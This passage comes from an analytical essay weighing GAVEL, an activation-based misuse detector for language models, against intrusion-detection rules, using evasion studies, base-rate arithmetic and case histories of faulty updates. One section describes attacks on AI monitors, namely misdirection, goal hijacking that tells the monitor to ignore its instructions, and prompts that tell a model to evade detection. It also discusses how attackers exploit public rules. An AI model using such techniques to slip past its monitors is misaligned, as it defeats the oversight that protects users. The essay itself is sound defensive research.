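The proof does not cover the current version of GAVEL, because its classifier learns from sentences written by GPT-4.1 and not from anything an attacker has sent. But people building a community library would naturally want example sentences from real attacks, and attackers could then influence the training data. Owners would also want very few false alarms, which in the proof leads to more missed attacks. They could not count on a gap between attacks and normal use, because ordinary newsletters contain the same elements as the phishing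 rule.

### Missed attacks in Sigma and Snort

In *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023), Uetz, Herzog and colleagues tested how easily attackers could get around Sigma rules that companies use. They examined all 292 rules that covered new programs starting on Windows, which made up 41 percent of the library in February 2021. For each rule, they tried to perform the malicious action on a test computer and confirm that the rule fired. They then looked for a way to perform exactly the same action without matching the rule or setting off a new one.

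| Result | Rules |
|---|---|
| Fully evaded | 110 |
| Partly evaded | 19 |
| Evasion seemed possible, but the team could not confirm it | 51 |
| The rule did not work in the first place | 12 |
| The remainder | 100 |

Uetz and colleagues fully or partly evaded 44 percent of the rules by making superficial changes to the command that started the program. They say rules are commonly open to evasion because rule writers focus on one concrete attack and don't foresee the variations, or because covering all the variations would make the rule too complex or too slow. They therefore consider it practically impossible to fix such rules by adding more patterns.

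The 44 percent is the share of rules that experts could evade when they tried. The team found no reliable data on the share of real attacks that go undetected. That share may differ, because an intruder who evades one rule may still set off another at a later step.

The same researchers built AMIDES, an add-on classifier, to catch evasions. It compares new events with the search terms in the Sigma rules and with ordinary events from the local network. They trained it on two weeks of events from an organisation with more than 50,000 users and tested it on the next two weeks. It caught 358 of the 512 evasions they had written, or 70 percent, with no false alerts on 74 million harmless events. At a lower threshold it would have caught 26 more, bringing the total to 75 percent, but it would also have raised roughly 3,500 false alerts, and only about one alert in ten would have been correct.

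These results are impressive, but the team wrote the evasions to get past the Sigma rules, not AMIDES. The harmless events also came from a rather uniform environment, a remote-controlled browser system that ran only 266 different programs.

Rules sometimes miss attacks for reasons other than disguise. In *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives*, Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues (2019) ran Snort with its default rules on recorded attacks and traced the causes of four misses.

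| Attack | Cause of the miss |
|---|---|
| Malicious PDF | The default rules did not cover it, although Emerging Threats had a rule that did. |
| Attack on Windows file sharing | Several rules named this vulnerability, but none fired. Suricata's default rules caught the attack. |
| SQL injection | A rule looked for a string common in such attacks, which this one did not contain. |
| Slow attack on a web server | The attack did not depend on the contents of packets, which Snort's rules inspect. |

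In the SQL case, Snort raised alerts for only 4 of 62 malicious connections, and those alerts were about small packets, not SQL. The rule also broke one of Snort's design principles, that rules should target a vulnerability rather than one exploit of it. Attackers can choose the strings in an exploit, but every exploit has to use the vulnerability. Four cases are too few to show how common each cause is, but they show that installing a rule with the right name doesn't guarantee detection.

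### Why meaning should be harder to change

Snort's principle should be easier to follow with activation rules. Two versions of a virus can have completely different bytes and still do the same thing when a computer runs them. Once someone has written the software that produces new versions, making each one takes almost no effort. But a scam has to work on a person, who responds to what it means. If a scammer frightens people into paying by threatening them with arrest, a version without the threat is a different and perhaps less profitable scam.

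In what Rozenfeld and colleagues call a "CE-level jailbreak", an attacker gets the harmful output without activating the elements in the rule. They argue that this is difficult because leaving out those elements would undermine the attack.

Emulation worked for a similar reason. The scanner examined the virus after it had decrypted itself, and GAVEL's detector examines activations after the model has interpreted the text. Metamorphic viruses evaded emulation because they had no fixed body to find. Paraphrasing does not seem to remove the pattern in activations in the same way, since the detector trained on English sentences also worked in Spanish and Mandarin.

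However, the classifier measures only activations that usually accompany a threat, so an attacker who can shift them enough does not have to give up the threat. The rule's author may also have chosen an element that the scam doesn't need, as in the earlier example of a tax scam that promises a refund. And the argument hardly applies to the rule for SQL injection, because that attack has to work on a database and attackers may be able to rewrite it as freely as a virus.

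### GAVEL against a GPT-4 judge

Rozenfeld and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-4, which again had the definitions behind the rules, on three kinds of disguised misuse.

In the misdirection test, large amounts of innocent text surrounded the harmful output. In the goal hijacking test, the attacker used text to tell the monitor to ignore its instructions. In the evasion test, the attacker told the model that it was being monitored and should achieve its goal without detection. The team counted an attack as successful if the model produced the harmful content at all, since an attacker could remove the innocent text afterwards.

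| Test | GAVEL, average TPR | GPT-4, average TPR | GAVEL, tax scams | GPT-4, tax scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Misdirection | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Goal hijacking | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Evasion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

GAVEL resists misdirection because innocent text can't cancel an element that its presence vector has already recorded in the window. The GAVEL paper reports no false positive rates for these tests.

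Goal hijacking works on monitors that follow instructions, which GAVEL's classifier doesn't do. The test therefore shows more about GPT-4's weaknesses than about how GAVEL would cope with an attack designed for it. A current model might also be harder to distract or hijack than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

The evasion test is the most relevant to variants because the model changed the harmful content itself. GAVEL did better than GPT-4 on seven of the nine kinds of misuse and equally well on SQL injection. It did worse only on tax scams, where its detection rate fell from 86 to 71 percent, while GPT-4 caught 91 percent.

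GPT-4 did better still without the definitions, catching every tax scam. The model may have toned down its threats when told to be subtle. GAVEL's rule requires a threat, and the definitions would have led GPT-4 to look for one too. This is a guess, since the team doesn't explain the drop, but it could be checked by reading the missed conversations. The definitions did help GPT-4 catch disguised conversations that reinforced delusions. It caught 56 percent of them with the definitions and 29 percent without.

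In another test, a model promoted a medical service while presenting its advice as unbiased. GAVEL detected 73 percent of 250 such conversations and raised one false alarm on 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 detected 24 percent and raised no false alarms. This is some evidence that activations can help reveal a hidden purpose. But the model had been told to promote the service, and if GPT-4 was given only the resulting advice, it had less information than GAVEL.

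None of these attackers adapted to GAVEL. The instructions in the evasion test were to use subtle language and avoid trigger words, which is general advice for evading any monitor. GAVEL's results therefore resemble the early success of automatic signatures that Newsome and colleagues described. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave attacks on the elements to future work. Research has shown that adaptive attackers can evade other activation monitors. *Activation Monitoring* found that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, but that may not be enough against them.

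### What the attacker can study

Attackers have an advantage if they can read the rules. Ficke and colleagues point out that open rules let attackers plan an evasion without trial and error against a live system, and Uetz and colleagues see the same danger in Sigma. Cohen had already warned that a virus author who knows a detection threshold can keep the virus within it.

Aickelin and colleagues favour the opposite view on balance, because attackers defeat closed products too, and openness lets users fix weaknesses as soon as someone finds them and adapt the software to their own needs. None of these studies compared public rules with secret ones, so how much secrecy helps is still a matter of judgement.

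Anyone reading the formula in a GAVEL library could see that the tax rule requires a threat, so other members might add a rule for refund scams before anybody exploited the gap. GAVEL also lets owners combine public rules and sentences with private ones.

A working copy of the detector is probably more useful to an attacker than the text of a rule. Anyone can install Snort with its public rules and test an attack in private. Users of a hosted model can't do this with GAVEL because the provider keeps the model and the classifier. But if the model stops in the middle of a reply, they can tell that something triggered a rule. A provider could reveal less by recording the alert and letting the model continue, but then the user would get the harmful reply.

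Uetz and colleagues think attackers would find it hard to evade AMIDES because they get only one attempt before defenders are alerted. This is less reassuring for a chat service, where someone who loses an account may be able to open another.

The attacker's position also depends on who controls the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

| Situation | What the attacker can do |
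|---|---|
| Hosted model, private rules | Observe the service's responses |
| Hosted model, public rules | Observe the responses and read the formulas and example sentences |
| A company's service built on an open-weight model, public rules | Build a similar detector and test against it in private |
| The attacker's own copy of an open-weight model | Run the model without any monitor |

Activation rules can't restrain someone who runs the model on their own hardware. Signature scanners have had less of this problem because defenders install them on computers they control. An activation library can therefore protect only services whose operators want to enforce its rules.

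If a company builds its service on an open-weight model, its protection depends heavily on whether its detector differs from the one an attacker could make. AMIDES trains on each network's own harmless events, so two organisations with the same rules would get different classifiers. GAVEL does not train on harmless data, so two detectors made from the same model and the same public sentences might differ only in their layers, their thresholds and the randomness in training. Nobody has tested whether a conversation that gets past one would also get past the other. Researchers could find out with little effort by training several detectors and comparing which conversations each one misses.

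Differences between detectors would help only against evasions that exploit a weakness in one classifier. If a rule's formula leaves out a kind of scam, every faithful copy of the rule will miss it on any model. Keeping settings secret also offers limited protection in theory, because the bounds Venkataraman and colleagues proved hold even if the attacker does not know how the system is tuned.

Cohen recommended that users vary their defences, arguing that if all defences were identical, there could be an "ultimate virus" that beat them all. An owner could add some variety by training on private example sentences as well as the public ones, and could write private rules to cover gaps in the public formulas. But the more of this each owner does, the less work the shared library saves.

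## Why accurate rules still produce mostly false alarms

Attackers who keep changing their methods push defenders towards broader rules, which fire on more harmless activity. But even a narrow, accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones. Axelsson (2000) worked through the arithmetic for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and it also applies to conversations with a language model.

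### Axelsson's result

Precision is the probability that a case is harmful (*H*) given that the detector has raised an alert (*A*). Bayes' rule gives it as

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A)}.$$

Here $P(A \mid H)$ is the true positive rate and $P(H)$ is the base rate, *b*. Alerts come from both harmful and harmless cases, so $P(A) = \text{TPR} \cdot b + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-b)$, and therefore

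$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot b}{\text{TPR} \cdot b + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-b)}.$$

Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it, because the test wrongly flags about 100 healthy people for every sick person it finds. Most people guess that the chance is much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

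He then imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. A detector that catches every intrusion and fires on 1 in 100,000 harmless records has a precision of about two thirds. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, its precision drops to 58 percent. If it instead catches every intrusion but fires on 1 in 1,000 harmless records, its precision falls to about 2 percent. When attacks are this rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on the true positive rate.

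Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, in which several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best signature-based system in a large test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to meeting the requirement. But the test used simulated traffic, and he doubted that it included enough unfamiliar harmless activity to expose false alarms.

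### GAVEL on ordinary conversations

In a test on 1,000 conversations, GAVEL's false positive rates on ordinary conversations were 8.8 percent for UltraChat and 0.8 percent for DialogSum. To calculate precision from these rates, we assume that GAVEL catches 95 percent of harmful conversations, about the same as in its main test, and that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. For a service that handles a million conversations, this gives the following results:

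| | At the UltraChat rate | At the DialogSum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 87,991 | 7,999 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The base rate here is an assumption. It surely differs between a bank's assistant and a general chatbot, and it could rise suddenly if a criminal group started using a service. The next table varies the base rate and keeps everything else the same.

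| Share of harmful conversations | Precision at the UltraChat rate | Precision at the DialogSum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.8% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Only one of the eight combinations gives an operator more correct alerts than false ones, and it requires 1 percent of all conversations to be harmful. At that rate, the amount of harmful use would be a more urgent problem than the rule's precision.

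At the DialogSum rate, with 1 harmful conversation in 10,000, a flagged conversation is still 117 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. Alerts are therefore a good way to choose which conversations to look at, although nearly all flagged conversations will be innocent.

For half of its alerts to be correct at that base rate, GAVEL would need to fire on no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless conversations. A test on 1,000 conversations is too small to show whether it meets that limit. To be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate was below 1 in 10,000, an owner would have to run about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Each harmless set in GAVEL's main test had only 500 conversations, and no false alarms in 500 would be compatible with a true rate of 0.6 percent. The false alarm rate of 0.00 that Rozenfeld and colleagues report for most kinds of misuse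 therefore can't rule out a precision below 2 percent.

It is also surprising that GAVEL fired far more often on UltraChat, which is ordinary chat, than on the harmless conversations in the main test, which closely resembled misuse. The activation classifier, GAVEL's closest competitor, often fired on the phishing look-alikes but flagged only 3 percent of UltraChat and none of DialogSum. GAVEL had a large advantage in false alarms on the look-alikes, but not on general conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't break down the UltraChat alarms by rule, so it isn't clear whether one bad rule caused most of them or each rule contributed a few.

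### More rules and longer conversations

If each rule contributed a few, a larger library would make matters worse. With *k* rules that each fire on a share *f* of harmless conversations, and whose errors are independent, the share that triggers at least one rule is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

Nine rules with a false positive rate of 1 percent each would together fire on 8.6 percent of harmless conversations, close to the UltraChat figure. Rules with a tenth of that false positive rate would produce as many false alarms in a large enough collection.

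| Rules, each with an FPR of 0.001 | Harmless conversations that trigger at least one |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 3,000, about the size of Sigma | 95% |

Real errors would be correlated. Four of GAVEL's nine rules depend on "create content", so a conversation that wrongly triggers one is more likely to trigger another. This overlap lowers the combined false alarm rate. For 500 rules that each misfire on 1 conversation in 1,000, the combined rate could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if they all misfired on the same conversations, to 50 percent, if no two ever did. An owner also wouldn't install every rule in the library. But a contributor who tests a new rule alone, finds one false alarm in a thousand conversations and publishes it can't see the combined rate. To keep that rate at 1 percent, 500 independent rules would each have to stay below about 1 in 50,000.

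Long conversations have a similar effect because GAVEL's classifier examines every token. Suppose that it falsely detects a given element on one token in 10,000, and that these errors are independent. In a conversation of 2,000 tokens, the element then appears at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2000} \approx 0.18.$$

The figure is 2 percent at 200 tokens and 86 percent at 20,000. GAVEL's window usually spans the whole conversation, so one false detection near the beginning counts until the end. A threshold that works for short questions could therefore fail in long conversations.

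Assuming that token errors are independent probably overstates how many conversations they affect, because neighbouring tokens share a context and errors tend to cluster. GAVEL's classifier reads five tokens at a time. If each error covered all five, the same token error rate would affect about 4 percent of 2,000-token conversations instead of 18 percent.

A shorter window would reduce false alarms from rules that require two elements. Under the original assumptions, both elements would be falsely detected in 3.3 percent of 2,000-token conversations that contain neither, but within 200 tokens of each other in only about 0.8 percent. However, the rule would miss a scammer who mentions taxes and makes the threat more than 200 tokens later.

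### Correct matches on harmless acts

A rule can also raise a false alarm when the classifier makes no mistake. If a shop owner asks a model to write a newsletter for a spring sale, the newsletter satisfies the phishing rule because it invites customers to click a link. A better classifier would detect the rule's elements more reliably and so raise this alarm more often. If 1 harmless conversation in 200 were a request like this, the rule would have a false positive rate of 0.5 percent even with a perfect classifier. With 1 harmful conversation in 10,000, its precision could not exceed 2 percent.

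*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a security analyst's account of a client that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the SQL command that deletes a table from a database, so every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection. The analyst considered the signature poor but could not switch it off, presumably because it was also there to catch real attacks.

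Analysts call an alert a benign trigger when the rule has matched what it was written to match but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that keep an old version because other software needs it. One analyst called rules like this noisy but said they were doing exactly what they should.

The two problems need different remedies. If a model's cookery advice triggers "threaten", the owner can add better example sentences, retrain the classifier or raise the threshold. None of these is the right remedy for the newsletter, where the formula is too broad. The formula needs a condition that separates phishing from marketing, but maintainers of security rules usually settle for an exclusion because it is quicker.

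GAVEL may already raise no alarm on some newsletters, if its classifier learned narrower elements than the formula implies. An owner can't rely on this, because a classifier rebuilt for another model may learn the broader idea. Improving the example sentences could also teach the classifier the broader idea, which would cause many false alarms on newsletters about spring sales.

### What arrives in a security team's queue

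In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how these problems combine in practice. They obtained 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre (SOC) of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022. The centre averaged 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 24,000 a day from December 2020, after it improved its rules and began blocking some traffic automatically. The team sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause.

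| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| An attacker broke in or did damage | 0.01% |
| An attacker tried and failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The figure of 0.01 percent is an imperfect measure of the rules' precision. A rule that detects a failed attack has worked correctly, even though analysts may not need to act on it. The benign triggers also include 2.6 million notices that the logging system had failed, which nobody would mistake for an attack, and 2.7 million triggers from outside firms testing the centre's defences at its request. The true alerts are a poor sample, because 1,101 of the 1,114 came from a single break-in.

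The data also come from a single centre with an unusually open network, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and from only one monitoring tool. But the open network does not explain why so many benign triggers were activities that the organisation had arranged or accepted. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a test program that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

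Automatic blocking dealt with 45 percent of alerts in the second period but left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine. If the team had shared these equally and spent a minute per alert, each person would have needed about 25 hours a day, so they evidently didn't read them all. Even so, alerts led the team to seven of the 11 successful attacks during the study, including a case of cryptocurrency mining that raised just one of that day's 24,921 alerts. The alerts were useful despite their low precision, but finding an attack depended on people who could tell which ones were odd.

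Interviews give a similar picture with less exact numbers. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most false positives were benign triggers. The "99%" in their study's title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that were false positives. In their survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely, with one respondent finding a threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated and another in 50 of 200. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not regard false positives as a serious problem. This may be because staff thought a rule that fired on a benign trigger had done its job, and so did not call the alert false.

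### Alert fatigue

Operators who receive mostly false alarms stop taking them seriously. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, so he turned to research on people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cited advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle a building's alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

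The best-known case in computing is the 2013 theft of customers' card details from the American retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a 1.6-million-dollar malware detector raised an alarm, and the security team in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The researchers think the staff may have doubted the alarm, which is plausible but hard to confirm afterwards. Companies investigated only 4 percent of their alerts, according to a Ponemon Institute report quoted by Katz and Livshits.

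Some teams also have reasons to report alarms they doubt. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they report almost anything suspicious, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Contributors to an activation library might behave the same way, since missing a widely reported scam would embarrass them, while strangers would have to handle the false alarms from a noisy rule.

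Better writing can reduce the noise. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied the rules of a commercial SOC, drew up six design principles, discussed them with experienced rule designers, and then measured how they affected analysts' work. Their results link four habits to significantly more unnecessary work:

- detecting an attack through a proxy, something that merely tends to accompany it;
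- failing to limit repeated alerts;
- failing to separate successful attacks from failed ones;
- matching generic traits in the hope of wider coverage.

Each habit likely has a counterpart in activation rules. GAVEL's election propaganda rule detects propaganda by proxy, since it looks for created content about electoral politics. A rule could fire repeatedly in the same conversation unless its owner limits it to one alert. It might also fire when the model refuses a phishing request and mentions links and personal details while explaining why. An owner could reduce these alerts by checking whether the model complied. The trait "create content" is very generic, and it is there to widen coverage.

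### How far conjunctions, thresholds and second checks help

Rules like GAVEL's can make false alarms much rarer by requiring several elements at once. If two elements are each falsely detected in 1 percent of conversations, and these errors are independent, both are falsely detected in only 0.01 percent. At the assumed base rate, about half of the alarms would then be correct.

The calculation holds only if both elements are really absent. In a request for help with a tax return, only the threat condition prevents an alarm. Alternatives joined by OR weaken the protection further. In a request for a long blog post, "create content" is present, and any one of three other elements is enough to trigger the phishing rule. If each falsely appears in 18 percent of 2,000-token conversations, as calculated above, the rule fires on

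$$1 - (1-0.18)^3 \approx 45\%$$

of such requests. GAVEL's measured rates are much lower, so its token errors must be rarer or more clustered than that calculation assumed. But a formula that looks like a strict combination of conditions may in practice depend on a single one.

Owners can also raise thresholds. Rozenfeld and colleagues offer the continuous rule score for this purpose, and with it, nearly all their rules separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly. But the threshold may have to rise so far that it misses many harmful conversations. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width, and the current threshold catches 95 percent of harmful conversations with the DialogSum false positive rate. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold high enough to make half of all alerts correct would catch only about 58 percent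 of harmful conversations. Starting from the UltraChat rate, it would catch about 10 percent. Real scores may be distributed more favorably, but a test with a few hundred conversations gives little information about the extreme ends of the curves, where this threshold would lie.

The most promising reply is that a second check, such as a larger model that reads only flagged conversations, could discard most of the false alerts. If it kept 95 percent of the correct alerts and 1 percent of the false ones, the million conversations above would yield 90 correct alerts and 80 false ones at the DialogSum rate, a precision of 53 percent. At the UltraChat rate, there would be 880 false alerts and precision would be 9 percent. The second check would read between 0.8 and 8.8 percent of all conversations, so it could use a fair amount of compute on each one without adding much to the total.

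Network defenders have had success with a related method. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) built a model that combines weak signals from many alerts and tested it at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It identified all 592 attacks with only two false positives. However, the test covered only one company, and a model that works on alerts can't detect an attack that raised none. The 1 percent figure in the calculation above could be optimistic for language models, because the second check receives only conversations the first has flagged, and these may be harder to judge than average.

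Waiting for more evidence is cheaper. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) starts from the same dilemma: acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies under which the defender waits before responding. To see what waiting could achieve, suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is harmful and behaves harmfully in every conversation. Each alert multiplies the odds that a user is harmful by TPR/FPR, provided that errors are independent:

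$$\text{odds after } n \text{ alerts in a row} = \frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\right)^n$$

At the DialogSum rate, the probability that the user is harmful is 1.2 percent after one alert and 59 percent after two. At the UltraChat rate, it is only 11 percent after three alerts.

Acting only on repeated alerts works for random classifier errors but badly for benign triggers. The shop owner writes a newsletter every month, so the second alert adds almost no information to the first. The policy would single out regular customers with a harmless habit, and it would let a real scammer finish the first scam.

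### When a false alarm stops the user

A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, and the person whose activity triggered it usually never finds out. If GAVEL stops the model in the middle of a reply, the shop owner loses the newsletter, and the interruption may imply that the owner is committing fraud. At the rates above, a service that stopped every flagged conversation would stop 95 harmful ones per million conversations and interrupt between 8,000 and 88,000 innocent ones. A faulty shared update could cause these interruptions at many companies at once.

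Whether that is worth it depends on the harm. Let *h* be the harm that a correct block prevents, *c* the cost of a wrong one and *p* the precision. Blocking every flagged conversation is worthwhile only if $p\,h > (1-p)\,c$, or

$$\frac{h}{c} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For blocking to be worthwhile, a correct block must prevent at least 84 times as much harm as a wrong one causes at the DialogSum rate, and 926 times as much at the UltraChat rate. Helping with a scam that takes someone's savings may well be 84 times as bad as losing a newsletter. That is much harder to argue for helping with a partisan leaflet, so two rules with identical error rates could justify different actions. A shared library can suggest an action for each rule, but the harm from a wrong block depends on the service. The same interruption could irritate a student on one service and leave a hospital clerk without an urgent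 letter on another.

Security teams have been reluctant to automate such decisions. Target's detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because false alarms have made most SOCs unwilling to let a tool make decisions that could disrupt the business. The supercomputing centre did block automatically, with a system meant to act only on high-confidence patterns, but about 39 percent of the alerts it handled were still benign triggers. Some of these came from security firms' scanners, which were meant to be treated as attackers.

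## How quickly new rules arrive and what a faulty update does

Update lag is the time between when a threat appears and when the defender has a working rule for it installed. Someone has to notice the threat, write a rule, test it and publish it, and then each user has to install it. A supplier can save time by testing less and by sending every update to all its users at once. But then an error also reaches all of them at once, and a single false positive can stop work at thousands of companies.

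### How long public rules took to appear

For 14 malware families, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues measured the time from public disclosure to the family's first YARA rule in a public repository. The table gives six of their results.

| Malware | What it does | Days to the first public rule |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Ransomware that spread by itself | 0 |
| Sunburst | Backdoor hidden in a software update | 2 |
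| BlackCat | Ransomware | 79 |
| Emotet | Installs other malware | 1,236 |
| AgentTesla | Steals passwords | 1,476 |
| QakBot | Banking malware that later installed other malware | 4,589 |

The team attributes the gap to publicity. Someone published a rule for WannaCry the same day it locked computers around the world, while QakBot, whose operators benefited from going unnoticed, had no rule for more than 12 years.

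Each delay is counted from when a malware family became publicly known, so the figures leave out the time before anyone noticed it. People already knew about QakBot, but nobody had released a free rule for it. Antivirus companies may well have had private signatures for it all along. The team chose the 14 families to contrast famous attacks with quiet ones, so an average across them would mean little.

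Commercial antivirus also had delays. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) reported that antivirus software on individual computers had detection rates as low as 35 percent for the newest malware, and that new threats went undetected for an average of more than 48 days. Those figures are out of date, since products now rely on much more than signatures. The paper proposed moving scanning into a network service that ran several detection programs on each suspicious file. An update to such a service protects every user immediately, which almost eliminates the installation stage.

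### Rules against exploits

A rule against attacks on a software flaw needs to arrive before the exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) examined 45 flaws disclosed between 2019 and 2025, all with public exploit code. Of these, 37 received a public rule from Sigma, Splunk or Elastic, another maker of log-search software. In 33 cases the exploit came first, by a median of 22 days.

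Analysts write these rules by hand, and the public description of a flaw contains few of the details they need. The team's own rules contained 136 specific values, such as file names and parts of web addresses, and the descriptions included five of them. Exploit code has to contain such values to work, so the team built Encore, a program that translates exploit code into rules without running it.

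Encore's rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, including nine of the ten disclosed after the team had frozen the table that links program commands to log entries. For 31 of the 43, the rules recognised only a request to the vulnerable part of a website, which gives an analyst a lead but is not evidence of an attack. The rules for the other 12 matched part of the exploit itself and raised no alerts on 27,081 legitimate requests. Writing a rule can take very little time once an exploit is public, but attackers get the exploit on the same day.

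Some suppliers are faster than the 22-day median suggests. Katz and Livshits matched 176 disclosed flaws to signatures from Emerging Threats. Many signatures appeared on the day of disclosure, a sizeable share came at least two weeks later, and some came before disclosure, a few by more than a month. Advance notice probably explains some of the early signatures. Microsoft gives selected security companies details of the flaws before it releases its monthly patches. The team that writes Snort's official rules publishes matching rules on the day the patches come out.

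How much lag defenders can tolerate depends on how soon attackers act. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the mean time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to 5 days for those published in 2026. Both figures exaggerate the fall. A flaw published in 2026 can't yet have a delay of a year. Nearly all the records also appear in a US government list that began only in late 2021, so a flaw from 2018 could hardly show a delay of much less than three years. The direction is probably right, because a second series, dated by the appearance of exploit code, also falls.

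Rules are most useful in the period before users install a patch. Shoaib and colleagues note that attackers began trying to exploit Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, within a day of its disclosure, while patching of popular websites took about two weeks to level off. In *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023), Pauley, Barford and McDaniel used two years of internet scanning traffic to trace when attackers exploited 63 vulnerabilities. They conclude that defenders make too little use of intrusion detection against critical flaws.

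### What subscribers pay for

Writing rules promptly takes paid staff. In 2005 Sourcefire, the company Roesch had founded to sell a commercial version of Snort, introduced a licence that gave paying subscribers its new rules first. *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017) reports that under later terms, subscribers received rules in real time and registered users received them 30 days after release. Volunteers ran a separate free collection, which grew into Emerging Threats and eventually added a paid edition.

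The 30-day delay for registered users is long compared with how quickly exploits appear. Shoaib and colleagues found that, for serious flaws on the US list that had public exploit code, the code appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. If a supplier releases a rule on the day of disclosure, subscribers get it 12 days before exploit code appears in the median case, and registered users get it 18 days after.

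The supplier imposes that wait on a finished rule only because subscribers are paying for early access. Without their money, the rule might have come later for everyone, or never. Nobody has measured how much sooner paid staff write rules than volunteers would. In the YARA results, volunteers responded quickly to famous attacks, so the main benefit of paid staff may be attention to threats that aren't in the news.

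If an activation library also sold early access, large AI companies would probably get new rules first, and scammers could move to smaller services that were still waiting for the rules.

### Three errors that reached everyone

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a signature file meant to detect a virus called Wecorl. On computers running a common version of Windows XP, the file also matched `svchost.exe`, a program that Windows needs to run. McAfee's software blocked or quarantined the program, and the computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. Several hospital emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries, according to eWeek.

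McAfee first said the update had passed its quality tests, but later explained that a recent change to its testing environment had let the faulty file through. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported that the company estimated less than half of one percent of its business customers were affected, while some outsiders guessed 300,000 machines were. One security executive expected repairs to average 30 minutes of manual work per machine, which would come to 150,000 hours for 300,000 machines.

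Many companies updated all their computers through a central McAfee tool. According to *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010), this tool apparently spread the faulty file faster and then could not undo the damage, because the affected computers were off the network. McAfee released a corrected file within about eight hours, but in most cases someone had to install it at each machine. One of Bruneau's readers, whose computers seemed unaffected, wrote that his organisation always tested new signature files on a small group of machines first.

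McAfee promised three rounds of testing before each release, in its main laboratory, a second laboratory and its own IT department, according to 404 Tech Support (2010). Its competitor Trend Micro had earlier pledged to test more after one of its updates overloaded customers' processors, according to CRN's *McAfee Releases Flawed Patch*.

A few months before McAfee's error, SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, caused a false-positive storm, a sudden mass of false alarms at many sites, without anyone releasing a faulty update. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and by default treats an email as spam at 5 points. One rule gave points to emails dated far in the future. It searched the date for this pattern:

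```
/20[1-9][0-9]/
```

The pattern matches every year from 2010 to 2099, so on 1 January 2010 the rule began firing on almost all new email at every site that used the affected versions. In the project's official warning, *NOTICE*, O'Shea (2010) put the penalty at up to 3.6 points, enough to leave an ordinary message only 1.4 points below the threshold. Users could install a corrected rule or set its score to zero.

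According to *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010), someone reported the problem on 5 November 2008 and a developer corrected the source code on 30 June 2009, but the correction didn't reach the update service until the evening of 1 January 2010, 185 days after it was made. It changed one digit so that the pattern began at 2020, which only postponed the problem by ten years. The delay in publishing the fix caused the damage, so a project that released updates more slowly in response to McAfee's error could cause a similar delay.

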